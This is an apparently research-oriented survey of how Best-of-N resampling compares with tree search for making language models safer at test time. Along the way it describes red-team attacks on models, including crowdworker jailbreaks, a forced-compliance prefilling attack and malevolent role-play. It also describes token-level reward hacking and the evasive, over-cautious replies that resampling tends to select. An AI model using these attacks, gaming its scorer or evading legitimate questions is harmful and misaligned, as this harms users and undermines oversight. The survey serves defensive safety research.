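With informative intermediate scores, search can reach good responses that independent sampling would almost never produce. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) studies a method that builds a response step by step and can back up when a step looks bad. It also shows how to combine the two approaches by using guided generation, which improves coverage, to produce several candidates and then applying Best-of-N to them. However, Huang and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly designed search algorithms to maximise a reward they assume to be exact. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether search beats resampling with the flawed scorers available for safety.

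## Early safety tests with human attackers and toxicity classifiers

Researchers first tested resampling for safety in 2021 and 2022. They compared it with training on cleaner data, steering a model's internal activity as it writes, and training a model against a reward model, but not with tree search. Resampling did well in all three comparisons, but some of the harm measures researchers used have since proved unreliable.

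### Filtering toxic text, 2021

Language models of that period mostly continued whatever text they received. Because they had learned from the web, they sometimes continued harmless prompts with insults, threats or slurs. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) compared three remedies on a 1.4-billion-parameter model with no safety training.

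Welbl and colleagues filtered outputs at test time by resampling. To save computation, they drew at most four continuations, stopping as soon as a toxicity classifier scored one below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If none of the four passed, the system returned the one with the lowest score. This amounts to "rewind and repeat" with a limit of four draws and Best-of-4 as the fallback.

Training-data filtering means removing toxic documents and training a new model on the rest. The strictest version kept only 22% of the documents. PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models) adjusts a model's internal representations as it generates text, without retraining it. The adjustments steer the output towards text that a small classifier labels non-toxic, while keeping the predictions close to those of the unmodified model.

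The test used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 text openings from the web. Each system generated 25 continuations per prompt, and the Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity classifier, scored them. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored above 0.5. Welbl and colleagues ran PPLM on only 10,000 prompts to save computation.

| Method | Non-toxic prompts, 20 tokens | Toxic prompts, 20 tokens | Non-toxic prompts, up to 100 tokens | Toxic prompts, up to 100 tokens |
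|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 44% | 87% | 37% | 86% |
| PPLM | 25% | 76% | 22% | 80% |
| Strictest training-data filter | 17% | 41% | 4% | 24% |
| Test-time filter | 5% | 31% | 2% | 29% |
| Test-time filter and PPLM | 3% | 23% | 2% | 30% |
| Test-time filter and training-data filter | 1% | 8% | 0% | 5% |
| All three | 1% | 8% | 1% | 8% |

The test-time filter beat PPLM by a wide margin in every column, although PPLM had been the strongest method of its kind in an earlier comparison. Adding PPLM to the filter helped somewhat with short continuations but not with longer ones. The strictest training-data filter slightly beat the test-time filter on toxic prompts with longer continuations but did worse in the other three columns. Combining the two filters worked much better than either alone, as one would expect if cleaner training data gives the resampler better samples to choose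 from.

The measure is strict because one toxic text among 25 counts as a failure. Without a prompt, the unmodified model failed about 16% of the time, which implies that roughly 0.7% of its individual texts were toxic. The test-time filter reduced the failure rate to 1%, which implies that about 0.04% of individual texts were toxic.

Welbl and colleagues deliberately used different classifiers for filtering and grading. The filter was a version of BERT, a small language model, that they had trained on labelled online comments. The grader, the Perspective API, was also trained on labelled online comments, so the two may still share some mistakes.

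### What the toxicity scores missed

Welbl and colleagues also had a pool of 49 people rate 300 continuations from each system, with at least three ratings per sample. On average, their ratings, like the classifier's scores, showed lower toxicity with the remedies. The annotators also found little damage to the writing, with grammar, clarity and consistency with the prompt all staying within four percentage points of the unmodified model.

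Annotators often disagreed, however, with the Perspective API about the texts it still scored as very toxic after treatment. They judged most of those from the heavily treated systems to be false alarms, and the share of false alarms rose with the strength of the treatment. Many of these texts simply mentioned a minority group. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training-data filter. Differences between methods that all have very low toxicity scores may therefore reflect the classifier's errors more than any difference in harm.

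These errors also affect what a treated model can write. Welbl and colleagues measured this with loss, which is higher when a model assigns real text a lower probability. Filtering the training data raised the loss on all kinds of text, but most on text about or by marginalised groups. The unmodified model had predicted sentences about female and male actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about women. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unmodified model had predicted best. It also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English.

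For the test-time filter, loss rose by a similarly small amount for every group, between 0.09 and 0.13 per token. These results do not rule out a heavily biased filter, because Welbl and colleagues proved that such a filter may barely raise the loss. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss on a text of n tokens cannot rise by more than −ln(ε)/n per token. Suppose a filter accepts only one in a hundred texts that mention women and accepts everything else. Texts that mention women would almost disappear from the output, yet the loss on a 100-token text would rise by at most 0.046 per token, on top of a normal loss of about 3.4.

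Resampling has an advantage here, because a biased filter is easier to correct than a biased model. An operator can replace the classifier in a test-time filter at any time. Undoing a training-data filter means training the model again, which took Welbl and colleagues about five days on 128 processor cores. The strictest training-data filter also made the model less capable. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the 41.9% of an unfiltered model less than a third of the size.

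### A filter inside a dialogue system, January 2022

Google's LaMDA, a full conversational system, filtered out candidate replies that scored below a safety threshold and ranked the rest by quality. To train the safety classifier, Google collected 8,000 conversations in which crowdworkers chatted naturally, raised sensitive topics or tried to provoke the model. Other crowdworkers marked each reply as safe or unsafe against a list of objectives. To evaluate LaMDA, Google held back 1,166 of the hostile conversations, had each version of the model write the next reply, and asked crowdworkers to judge it.

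*LaMDA* gives these results for the largest model, which had 137 billion parameters:

| Version | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 88.0% | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| With safety and quality training, filtering and ranking | 94.6% | 92.8% | 77.1% | 23.2% |
| Full LaMDA, which also looks up facts | 95.2% | 92.3% | 79.0% | 25.7% |

Google's 137-billion-parameter model gave unsafe replies 12% of the time. Adding the safety and quality step cut that to 5.4%, and the full LaMDA system cut it to 4.8%. Model size had much less effect, since going from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters without the safety work lowered the unsafe share only from 15.2% to 12%. The smallest full LaMDA, with 2 billion parameters, gave unsafe replies 6.2% of the time, which made it safer than the 137-billion-parameter model without the safety work.

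It is unclear how much of this gain came from filtering. The same step also trained the model on 800,000 turns of dialogue that LaMDA's own classifiers had rated as safe and of good quality, so its candidates were probably safer even before filtering. The number of candidates is unlikely to explain the gain, since the pre-trained model also drew 16 replies per turn. It chose among them by their length and their probability under the model, without a safety score. A model can therefore draw many candidates and still be fairly unsafe if nothing selects for safety.

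Google's team listed several weaknesses in its measure. Crowdworkers mostly found common problems and missed rare ones. The labels recorded whether a reply was unsafe but not how bad it was, and the objectives reflected American norms. The first two weaknesses matter most for resampling, which can make rare, severe failures more common when the scorer rates them too highly.

### Human attackers against four kinds of model, 2022

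Later in 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had people attack a resampling system directly. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. Each attempt was a conversation, usually of one to four turns, on a topic the attacker chose. After every message, the attacker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the attacker rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

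The assistant behind the interface was one of four kinds, each in versions with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters:

- The plain model had one sample conversation in its prompt and no safety measures.
- The prompted model had 14 sample conversations that showed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The resampling system drew 16 replies from the prompted model and showed the two that a preference model rated least harmful.
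- The RLHF model started as the prompted model, and reinforcement learning then trained it to score well with the same preference model.

Ganguli and colleagues randomly assigned attackers to models without telling them which kind they faced. They trained the preference model on the attackers' choices between replies, which is why 17,739 attacks went to the largest prompted model. The resampling system received 3,981 attacks, about 1,300 at each model size.

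The experiment measured harm by the attacker's rating of success and by the preference model's score for the most harmful reply in the conversation.

Resampling was the hardest of the four systems to attack by the attackers' own ratings, which showed no clear trend with size for any system. By the preference model's score, it was the hardest to attack at the two smaller sizes and tied with the RLHF model at 52 billion parameters. On that score, the RLHF model became steadily harder to attack as it grew, while the other three stayed about the same.

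Selection appears to explain the resampling system's advantage over the prompted model, since both used the same underlying model. The 14 sample conversations made no discernible difference by themselves, which surprised Ganguli and colleagues because the same conversations had reduced toxicity in their earlier tests with a fixed list of prompts. They suggested that live attackers write more adversarial prompts than those on the list.

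Comparing resampling with RLHF comes close to comparing two uses of the same scorer, at answer time and in training. Resampling gave the smaller models protection that RLHF did not. At the largest size, the RLHF model matched resampling on the preference model's score while generating two replies per turn instead of 16.

Both systems still produced many harmful replies. In one published example, the resampling system first answered a harmful question and became reluctant only as the conversation got worse.

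### Why the resampled replies were evasive

Ganguli and colleagues believed that the resampling system resisted attacks partly by being evasive. A reply that changes the subject or declines to engage is rarely harmful, so selecting the least harmful reply often means selecting an evasive one. Suppose 5% of the model's replies to an attack are evasive and the scorer always ranks them highest. A single draw is then evasive 5% of the time, while Best-of-16 from the same model is evasive 56% of the time.

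Evasion is a reasonable response to a request for help with violence, but it makes the system less useful when the scorer treats sensitive, legitimate questions the same way. Anthropic had seen this tension between helpfulness and harmlessness before and had trained the preference model to value both, but the evasiveness remained. It is hard to say how serious it was, because the researchers reported only their impressions. They did not count evasive replies or test how the system treated ordinary users, whereas later benchmarks measure safety and helpfulness together.

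LaMDA's design reduces the incentive to be evasive. Once a reply passes the safety threshold, a higher safety score doesn't improve its rank, and the ranking favors replies that are specific to the conversation. Specificity matters because a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and everything else with "Ok" scores 70% when replies are judged only on whether they make sense, better than some large dialogue models of the time. Under LaMDA's formula, an evasive reply with a 90% chance of being sensible and a 10% chance of being specific would score 2.8, while a direct reply with chances of 85% and 80% would score 3.35, before any points for being interesting. The drawback is that a reply that only just passes the safety filter can outrank a much safer one.

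### How far the attack results can be trusted

The preference model both chose the resampling system's replies and provided one of the two measures of harm, so that measure is biased in favour of resampling. If the preference model scores a harmful reply as harmless, the system is more likely to select that reply, and the measure then also counts it as harmless. The RLHF model benefits in a similar way because it was trained to get high scores from the same preference model.

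The attackers' ratings do not have this problem, and resampling also did better on them, which is the best evidence in the study that the effect was real. But these ratings are noisy. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate 1,000 of the attacks again and compared their ratings with the attackers'. Agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure. All 1,000 attacks came from the largest prompted and RLHF models, so the reviewers did not check any ratings for the resampling system.

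Showing attackers two replies per turn probably made resampling look less effective than it is. An attacker who sees the two least harmful replies can pick the worse one, while ordinary Best-of-16 returns only the best. Suppose again that 90% of replies to a prompt are unsafe and that the scorer makes no errors. Best-of-16 returns an unsafe reply 18.5% of the time, but at least one of the top two is unsafe 51% of the time. For an unmodified model, showing two replies raises the chance of seeing an unsafe one only from 90% to 99%. In this example, showing two replies reduces the advantage of resampling by about a third, from roughly 72 percentage points to 48.

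Ganguli and colleagues used 16 samples throughout, so they did not test whether four would have been enough, or whether 256 would have led the system to pick replies that the preference model overrated. They also always used a preference model the same size as the model it scored, so they did not test whether a small model with a large scorer would have done better, and could not tell whether the flat trend with size came from the model or the scorer.

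The attackers were mostly amateurs. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attempts, and some reused a template to finish more tasks. The main results held in a statistical analysis that allowed for differences in the attackers' skill and in how harmful their aims were, but the analysis could not account for attacks that nobody tried. Anthropic's own staff found that they could get harmful text from the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character, a method that does not appear in the published attacks. Automated attacks on later models were a much harder test.

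### Resampling in detoxification research in 2026

Newer work on toxicity uses larger models and has more varied goals. Because people disagree about what is offensive, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Beyond a Global Norm* how sensitive each user was to six kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats. They based the estimates on conversations in which users had rated several replies to their prompts. The aim was to write a reply whose toxicity scores were close to those of the reply the user had liked best, so a less toxic reply was not automatically better.

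The study tested seven methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with 200 prompts and three runs each. Two of the methods used resampling. They drew several replies and kept the one whose scores from a separate classifier were closest to the user's profile. These two differ only in how they measure closeness.

| Method | Reduction in distance from the preferred reply's toxicity scores |
|---|---|
| Instructions and examples in the prompt | 47.4% ± 7.0 |
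| Steering internal activity | 34.6% ± 0.9 |
| Choosing each token with a toxicity classifier | 33.6% ± 8.5 |
| Resampling, simple distance | 31.2% ± 3.9 |
| Contrasting a polite and a toxic version of the model | 28.9% ± 5.2 |
| Resampling, distance adjusted for correlated scores | 28.5% ± 3.9 |
| Rewriting the user's prompt | 28.4% ± 8.6 |

The figures after the ± sign are standard deviations across the three runs. Apart from the first, the methods are too close together to rank with confidence. Resampling performed about as well as methods that need access to the model's internals, and only better instructions in the prompt, which require almost no extra computation, clearly beat it. However, the instructions seem to have worked mainly by making replies milder for everyone. When Diaconescu and colleagues checked whether the improvements were concentrated in the kinds of toxicity each user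 minded most, the instructions were among the worst methods and both forms of resampling were among the better ones. An operator could also combine the two, since instructions change the replies the model writes and resampling chooses among them.

Other recent studies don't include resampling as a baseline. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) proposes TIDE, which makes small changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. In each round, TIDE generates continuations from the current prompt and several slightly altered copies, scores them for toxicity, and uses the differences to adjust the prompt. It stops when the score falls below 0.5. In a test on 1,199 difficult prompts, Llama 3.1 8B wrote at least one toxic continuation in three tries for 61.7% of the prompts without TIDE and 6.0% with it.

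With this model, TIDE needs 17 continuations per round and 3.15 rounds on average, or about 54 scored continuations per run. Saglam and Kalogerias compared TIDE only with steering and guided decoding, not with the obvious alternative of drawing 54 ordinary continuations and keeping the least toxic. In the main tests, they ran the model with very little randomness, which makes repeated draws nearly identical, so resampling would have needed more randomness to compete. They also used the Perspective API both to guide TIDE and to grade it in the main results, an overlap that Welbl and colleagues had avoided in 2021. When they graded the same Llama continuations with another classifier, TIDE's average worst score was 0.123, compared with 0.127 for the best comparable rival.

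The Perspective API has changed over the years, so Saglam and Kalogerias reran every older method they compared. For the same reason, the 2021 percentages can be used to compare methods within that experiment but not to compare them with newer systems.

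## Tests against tree search at equal computing cost under attack

None of the early safety tests compared resampling with tree search. Qiu and colleagues did so in 2025, giving every method the same computing budget under an attack that forces the model's response to begin with compliant text. Best-of-N clearly beat both existing search methods they tried. They then built their own search method, SAFFRON-1, which beat Best-of-N.

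### Results at the same budget

The language model was Llama 3 8B, and the scorer was Llama Guard 3 1B, which rated only the text after the forced opening. Responses had at most 32 new tokens, or roughly 25 words. Qiu and colleagues measured compute in TFLOP (trillions of arithmetic operations), including the scorer's, and set each method's total to match the average for Best-of-32. They used the developers' recommended values for the rival methods' other settings.

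The first method compared with best-of-N was Rebase, a form of beam search. According to *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), Rebase had outperformed both ordinary sampling and Monte Carlo tree search on reasoning problems. The second was DeAL, a form of Monte Carlo tree search. The test prompts came from Ai2 Refusals, a set of 200 dangerous or offensive requests, and Harmful HEx-PHI, for which the published percentages are consistent with a set of 330 prompts. The table shows attack success rates.

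| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search (DeAL) | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search (Rebase) | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

On Ai2 Refusals, 57 of the 200 attacks succeeded against Best-of-N and 83 against beam search. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, and the gap on the other test set is even larger. The two search methods differ by only four prompts on Ai2 Refusals, which is too few to rank them.

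Best-of-32 still failed on 58% of HEx-PHI prompts. It would have failed on only 3% if every prompt had an 89.7% chance of an unsafe response and the scorer never erred. One likely reason for the gap is that coverage differs between prompts, and safe responses to some prompts are too rare to appear in 32 draws. The scorer may also have passed over safe responses. The experiment does not separate poor coverage from scorer error.

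Qiu and colleagues do not name the model that judged the final responses. If it makes some of the same mistakes as Llama Guard, the true attack success rates are higher than those in the table. This would affect every method that selects by Llama Guard's scores, so it would not necessarily change their ranking.

### Why search costs more: counting scorer calls

Qiu and colleagues attribute the poor results of search to what they call the exploration–efficiency dilemma. Exploring more continuations can make the output safer, but the scorer has to rate each one, which uses up the computing budget.

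Best-of-4 makes four scorer calls, one per response, regardless of length. A beam search that keeps four partial responses and considers four possible next tokens for each makes 16 calls per token. That comes to 512 calls for a 32-token response and 8,000 for a 500-token response.

The cost of a call, however, depends on whether the scorer keeps its intermediate results in a cache. With a perfect cache, each call processes only the newest token. Without one, the scorer reads the whole response again every time. Leaving aside the cost of reading the prompt, the example works out as follows:

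| Method | Scorer calls | Response tokens processed, with a cache | Response tokens processed, without a cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 128 | 128 |
| Token-by-token beam search | 512 | 512 | 8,448 |

A scorer with 1 billion parameters needs about 0.002 TFLOP per token, so the search uses 17 TFLOP for scoring without a cache and 1 TFLOP with one. Llama 3 8B needs about 2 TFLOP to write the four responses, so in this example scoring takes eight times as much computation as writing if there is no cache and half as much if there is. Qiu and colleagues gave Best-of-N the same caching system as SAFFRON-1, but they do not say whether the two search baselines also had it. If they did not, some of search's disadvantage in this experiment comes from the missing caching system.

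A search can also call the scorer less often by working in larger steps. With blocks of eight tokens, the same beam search would need 64 scorer calls instead of 512. But the language model would have to write 16 blocks in each round, which would raise the compute used for writing from 2 TFLOP to 8. Working token by token avoids this extra compute because a single pass through the language model gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

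Another way to reduce calls to the reward model is to search without it and score only complete responses. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a beam search of this kind, which ranks partial responses by their probability under the language model. The paper proposes a filter for tokens with low self-consistency, and its theory predicts better scaling than whole-response sampling on long, hard problems. This advantage depends on likely openings also being good ones. A successful jailbreak makes harmful openings likely, so the search would probably discard the safe ones before the reward model scored any response.

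### What the efficiency measure shows

To test whether more exploration is less efficient, Qiu and colleagues varied how widely the two existing methods searched. They defined efficiency as

log(limit / compute) / attack success rate

where the limit is an upper bound on compute that the experimenters choose. They used 500 TFLOP for beam search and 100 TFLOP for Monte Carlo tree search. A higher value is supposed to mean a more efficient defence. The last column below is a new calculation from their published figures, with a limit of 5,000 TFLOP.

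| Method | Compute (TFLOP) | Attack success rate | Published efficiency | Efficiency with a limit of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 2 children | 122.12 | 78.1% | 1.80 | 4.75 |
| Beam search, 4 children | 319.54 | 56.2% | 0.80 | 4.89 |
| Tree search, no lookahead | 80.70 | 90.6% | 0.24 | 4.55 |
| Tree search, 2 steps of lookahead | 86.92 | 87.5% | 0.16 | 4.63 |

"Children" are the continuations that the search considers for each partial response. More exploration lowers efficiency for both methods on the published figures, but raises it with the higher limit. The effect reverses at a limit of about 3,800 TFLOP for beam search and 700 TFLOP for Monte Carlo tree search. Nothing in the experiment justifies choosing one limit over another, so the measure cannot support the claim that more exploration is less efficient.

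The measure also favours methods that do very little. A single undefended response takes roughly 1 TFLOP, including a short prompt. With a limit of 500 TFLOP and an attack success rate of 89.7%, an undefended model would score 6.9, almost four times the score of the best beam search.

Going from two children to four in beam search took 2.6 times as much compute and cut attack success by 22 percentage points, or about 16 points per doubling of compute. Best-of-N reached an attack success rate of about 50% at 90 TFLOP, and Qiu and colleagues report that the strongest baseline needed about 190 TFLOP to reach 40%. If that baseline was Best-of-N, as their other results suggest, it improved by about 9 points per doubling. Wider exploration seems to have helped at least as much as extra samples, but beam search started from a much higher attack success rate.

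These figures are rough because this part of the study used only a tenth of the HEx-PHI prompts. All four published success rates are multiples of 1/32, which implies a sample of about 32 prompts. If so, the improvement from wider beam search is a difference of seven prompts, and the improvement from lookahead is a difference of one.

None of this affects the main comparison, which does not use the efficiency measure. On the small subset, at about 90 TFLOP, attack success was around 50% for Best-of-N, 70% for beam search and 80% for Monte Carlo tree search. The results on the full test sets are consistent with this.

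### Does search lose because there is nothing to vote on?

Qiu and colleagues offer a second explanation. In mathematics, a system can generate many solutions and return the most common final answer. This technique often helps search in reasoning tasks, but it doesn't work for safety questions because they are open-ended and have no single answer to vote on.

The lack of voting is a weak explanation for why search loses to Best-of-N in particular, because Best-of-N doesn't vote either. Systems that draw independent solutions to mathematics problems can also use voting, so removing it takes a benefit away from both methods. The explanation works only if voting helps search more than it helps sampling, and the experiment does not test that.

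Search methods can also work without voting. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), which introduced Rebase, separates generating candidates from choosing among them. A tree search can supply the candidates, and the system can then pick the one with the highest reward. The paper reports results for both this method and reward-weighted voting.

Voting would probably do harm under a successful attack, because if 90% of responses to a prompt comply with a harmful request, the majority answer is to comply.

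The way researchers count compute may better explain the contrast with mathematics. *s1* (2025), a study of reasoning models, notes that its token counts for Rebase leave out the reward model, which has to run an additional pass at every step. Such comparisons understate how much compute search uses. Wei and colleagues call for a standard way of reporting compute so that these results can be compared. Scorers may also be less accurate on unfinished responses in safety than in mathematics, which would hurt search regardless of how much compute it used.

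### How SAFFRON-1 beats Best-of-N

SAFFRON-1 is still a beam search, but its scoring takes much less computation. An ordinary process reward model reads a partial response with one proposed next token and returns one score. The SAFFRON-1 scorer reads only the partial response and returns a score for every possible next token. In an illustration by Qiu and colleagues, a single call on the words "to make a" gives 3.7 for "cake", 1.2 for "plan" and −5.4 for "bomb".

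The search repeats these steps until the response is complete:

1. For each of the N partial responses, list the most probable next tokens, up to about 80% of the total probability. This keeps the text fluent.
2. Call the scorer once for each partial response and look up the scores of the listed tokens.
3. Among all the possible extensions of all N responses, keep the N with the highest scores.

With a width of 4 and 32 tokens, this takes 128 calls, however many next tokens the search considers. That is a quarter of the 512 calls in the earlier example, but still many more than the four calls of Best-of-4. With a perfect cache, the scorer processes each token of each response only once, so the search gets guidance at every step for about the same scoring compute as Best-of-4.

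Qiu and colleagues trained this scorer to imitate Llama Guard. They took conversations from a public Anthropic dataset and had Llama Guard score them after every token, collecting 4 million scores. At each position, the new scorer learned to predict Llama Guard's score for the token that came next. It got no feedback on other possible next tokens, because scoring them all would have required too many calls to Llama Guard. Most of its predictions were within one point of Llama Guard's scores, which ranged from −10 to 10.

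Some tokens, including many from languages other than English, never appear in the training data. Qiu and colleagues prove that part of the scorer's output for such a token, its bias term, never receives a training signal and keeps its initial value, so the predicted reward can be arbitrary. This is dangerous because the search selects tokens with high scores. If an unseen token has a score of 8 and the best properly scored token has 3.7, the search will choose the unseen one, which is reward hacking at the level of a single token.

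SAFFRON-1 gives any token not seen in training a score of minus infinity, so the search can never choose it. Scores can still be wrong for tokens that appeared only once in training and for common tokens in contexts where they never appeared. The rule also makes it hard for the system to answer in languages the training data does not cover. Best-of-N with the original Llama Guard does not need this rule because Llama Guard scores text that the language model has already written.

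The third change is a cache that partial responses share. Responses in a beam search often have the same opening, and SAFFRON-1 stores the intermediate results for that opening only once. If four responses of 32 tokens share their first 24, the shared cache holds 56 tokens, compared with 128 for separate caches. Sharing also reduces processing time by about 42% under the paper's formula, in which time grows with the square of a text's length. Best-of-N gains less from this because its independent responses usually diverge early.

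With these changes, SAFFRON-1 cut the attack success rate to about 40% using 60 TFLOP, while the strongest baseline needed 190 TFLOP to do the same. On HEx-PHI, attack success fell from 82.7% at a width of 1 to 55.8% at 8, 38.2% at 32 and 33.6% at 64, an average drop of about 8 points per doubling.

Because it needs less compute, SAFFRON-1 can also use the main theoretical advantage of search, reaching responses too rare for independent sampling. If a safe response requires a token with 10% probability at each of five points, the language model produces it on average once in 100,000 samples. Best-of-32 would find it 0.03% of the time, while a search with good guidance could find it routinely.

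Qiu and colleagues did not test the three changes separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes two earlier methods, ARM and FaRMA, that also score all next tokens at once. The ARM paper, *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024), tested its version on toxic prompts with continuations of at most 20 tokens. *GenARM* (2024) trained a related model to predict the reward of each next token, with one version for harmlessness.

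### How far the result generalises

The experiment is a fair test, but it covers only one small language model, one scorer and one attack. Other attacks work through the prompt and don't fix the start of the response, which may change how early a scorer can detect a harmful response. With a larger language model and a scorer of the same size, the penalty for frequent scoring would shrink because scoring would take a smaller share of the total computation. Generating each token with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion would take about nine times as much computation.

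The 32-token limit could favour either tree search or best-of-N. Search has little room to correct a bad start, but it also needs few scorer calls. Real harmful answers usually run to hundreds of tokens, so a response cut off at 32 can count as safe because it begins by moralising, even if it would have gone on to comply.

The two existing search methods used their developers' settings, which were designed for other tasks, while SAFFRON-1 used settings chosen for this task, such as a minimum of 16 new tokens. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap between ordinary search and Best-of-N.

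The tests also do not show how the search affects the helpfulness of ordinary answers. Qiu and colleagues compared the wording of SAFFRON-1's responses with that of a model trained to resist the same attack, but only in case studies on harmful prompts. The trained model began 77% of its responses with the same sentence, while SAFFRON-1's responses were more varied.

SAFFRON-1 is also harder to deploy than Best-of-N. Its scorer works only with language models that divide text into the same tokens, so a model with a different vocabulary needs a newly trained scorer. The operator also needs the language model's token probabilities at every step, whereas Best-of-N needs only finished text. Neither method protects a model whose weights are public, because an attacker can skip the method and run the model directly.

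### Other comparisons of search and resampling for safety

No independent team appears to have repeated the equal-compute comparison by late 2026. Two other studies from 2025 compared beam search with Best-of-N for safety, using different measures of compute, and found the two methods about equal.

In *STAIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason about risks before answering. They tested it on harmful requests disguised by two jailbreak methods and scored each response from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. Training raised the average score from 0.41 to 0.88. Adding either Best-of-N or beam search raised it by about another 0.06.

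The beam search in this test worked with whole reasoning steps, and its scorer was trained on examples of partial reasoning. Zhang and colleagues matched the two methods by the number of steps generated, so they compared Best-of-8 with a search that kept two partial responses and tried four continuations of each. They did not count the scorer's computation, although they had built the scorer from the language model and it was about as large. Their tie is therefore compatible with the result of Qiu and colleagues, since search can match Best-of-N when scoring computation is left out and fall behind when it is counted. The high starting score also left little room for either method to pull ahead.

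Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, measured time instead. They used harmful prompts without jailbreaks on two 7-billion-parameter models, the safety-trained Beaver and Alpaca, which has no safety training. Each method tracked a safety budget during generation and heavily penalised any response that used it up. The table includes their own search method, InferenceGuard.

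| Model | Method | Safe responses | Average reward | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | No selection | 29.5% | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca | Best-of-200 | 60.1% | 7.5 | 58 |
| Alpaca | Beam search, N = 128 | 58.9% | 8.3 | 39 |
| Alpaca | Beam search, N = 256 | 61.8% | 8.7 | 82 |
| Alpaca | InferenceGuard, N = 128 | 88.1% | 7.1 | 65 |
| Beaver | No selection | 75.9% | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Beaver | Best-of-100 | 97.2% | 8.6 | 40 |
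| Beaver | Beam search, N = 128 | 97.4% | 10.3 | 39 |
| Beaver | InferenceGuard, N = 128 | 99.7% | 10.3 | 39 |

Ordinary beam search and Best-of-N took similar amounts of time and produced almost the same share of safe responses, but beam search earned higher rewards for helpfulness. Ji and colleagues used the same model to guide the selection and to judge safety, so the absolute safety rates are probably too high. Their baseline may also have been closer to blockwise decoding than to Best-of-N on complete responses, because they list a sample width of 32 tokens for Best-of-N and describe it as a form of block sampling.

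InferenceGuard did much better than both on Alpaca. When every continuation in a round fails, it tries again and forbids the tokens that the failed attempts used at the same positions. This pushes the model towards text it would rarely write, which directly addresses the coverage problem. The study did not test Best-of-N with a similar way to diversify its samples, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from searching.

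A stronger test of resampling under attack came in 2026, though without a direct comparison. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpec*, protected a 32-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model against seven attacks. Their system writes a response in segments, with a small model drafting and the large one checking. If the check finds a segment unsafe, the system goes back, inserts a reminder to consider whether the text is harmful, draws 20 new segments from the small model and keeps the safest. Removing one part at a time gave these average attack success rates:

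| Version | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65% | 51% |
| 20 new segments, no reminder | 44% | 45% |
| Reminder, one new segment | 27% | 16% |
| Reminder and 20 new segments | 7% | 7% |

Resampling alone helped only a little, and the reminder with a single new segment worked better than 20 new segments without it. The likely reason is again coverage. If 1% of possible continuations are safe, 20 draws include a safe one 18% of the time. If the reminder raises the share to 10%, 20 draws include one 88% of the time. The results show that changing what the model is likely to write can matter more than how a system chooses among its drafts. Xu and colleagues did not test Best-of-N on whole responses or any form of tree search, so their results cannot show which of the two would have done better.

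*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports a similar pattern in compute use. Its method makes a model safer by mixing in the token probabilities of a second, safety-trained model. It can also keep several partial responses and have a language model judge them. With one response and no judge, the method achieved about 80% of its full safety gain using roughly twice the compute of normal generation. Keeping three responses and adding the judge supplied the other 20% but raised compute to about five times normal.

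## General alignment and reasoning tests, where guided search sometimes wins

Ordinary tree search lost to Best-of-N under attack, but it has done better on everyday requests and mathematics problems. Most of these tests use some form of blockwise decoding, which applies Best-of-N to one short block of text after another and can reach a given score with far fewer samples than Best-of-N on whole responses. A higher score may not mean a better answer if the scorer judges unfinished text poorly, so it matters whether a separate judge rated the final responses.

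### Controlled Decoding, 2023

Mudgal and colleagues trained a prefix scorer in their work on blockwise decoding, first posted in 2023. This model reads an unfinished response and predicts the reward it will earn if the language model finishes it in the usual way. The simpler of their two training methods, FUDGE, teaches the scorer to predict a finished response's final reward from every earlier point in it. Their own method, CD-Q, uses the fact that the expected reward at any point is the average of the expected rewards after each possible next token, weighted by that token's probability. It trains the scorer's predictions to follow the same rule.

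The first test rewarded longer responses. A program can measure length exactly, so no judge was needed. With CD-Q as the scorer, choosing among six candidates per block gave about the same average length and KL divergence as Best-of-50 while generating roughly an eighth as much text. Blockwise decoding did much worse with the FUDGE scorer, which predicted length less accurately.

The second test was on helpful and harmless conversation. Small PaLM 2 models did the scoring, and a separate, much larger PaLM 2 model judged the results. Blockwise decoding improved substantially on the unmodified model and beat models trained on preferences with PPO and IPO, but it did not match Best-of-K. A third test, on summarising Reddit posts, gave the same result.

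The likely reason is the difference in scorer quality. On a test set of human comparisons, the reward model used for Best-of-K agreed with people 70.9% of the time, while both prefix scorers agreed about 63%. These comparisons used complete responses, so the prefix scorers were less accurate even without having to judge partial text.

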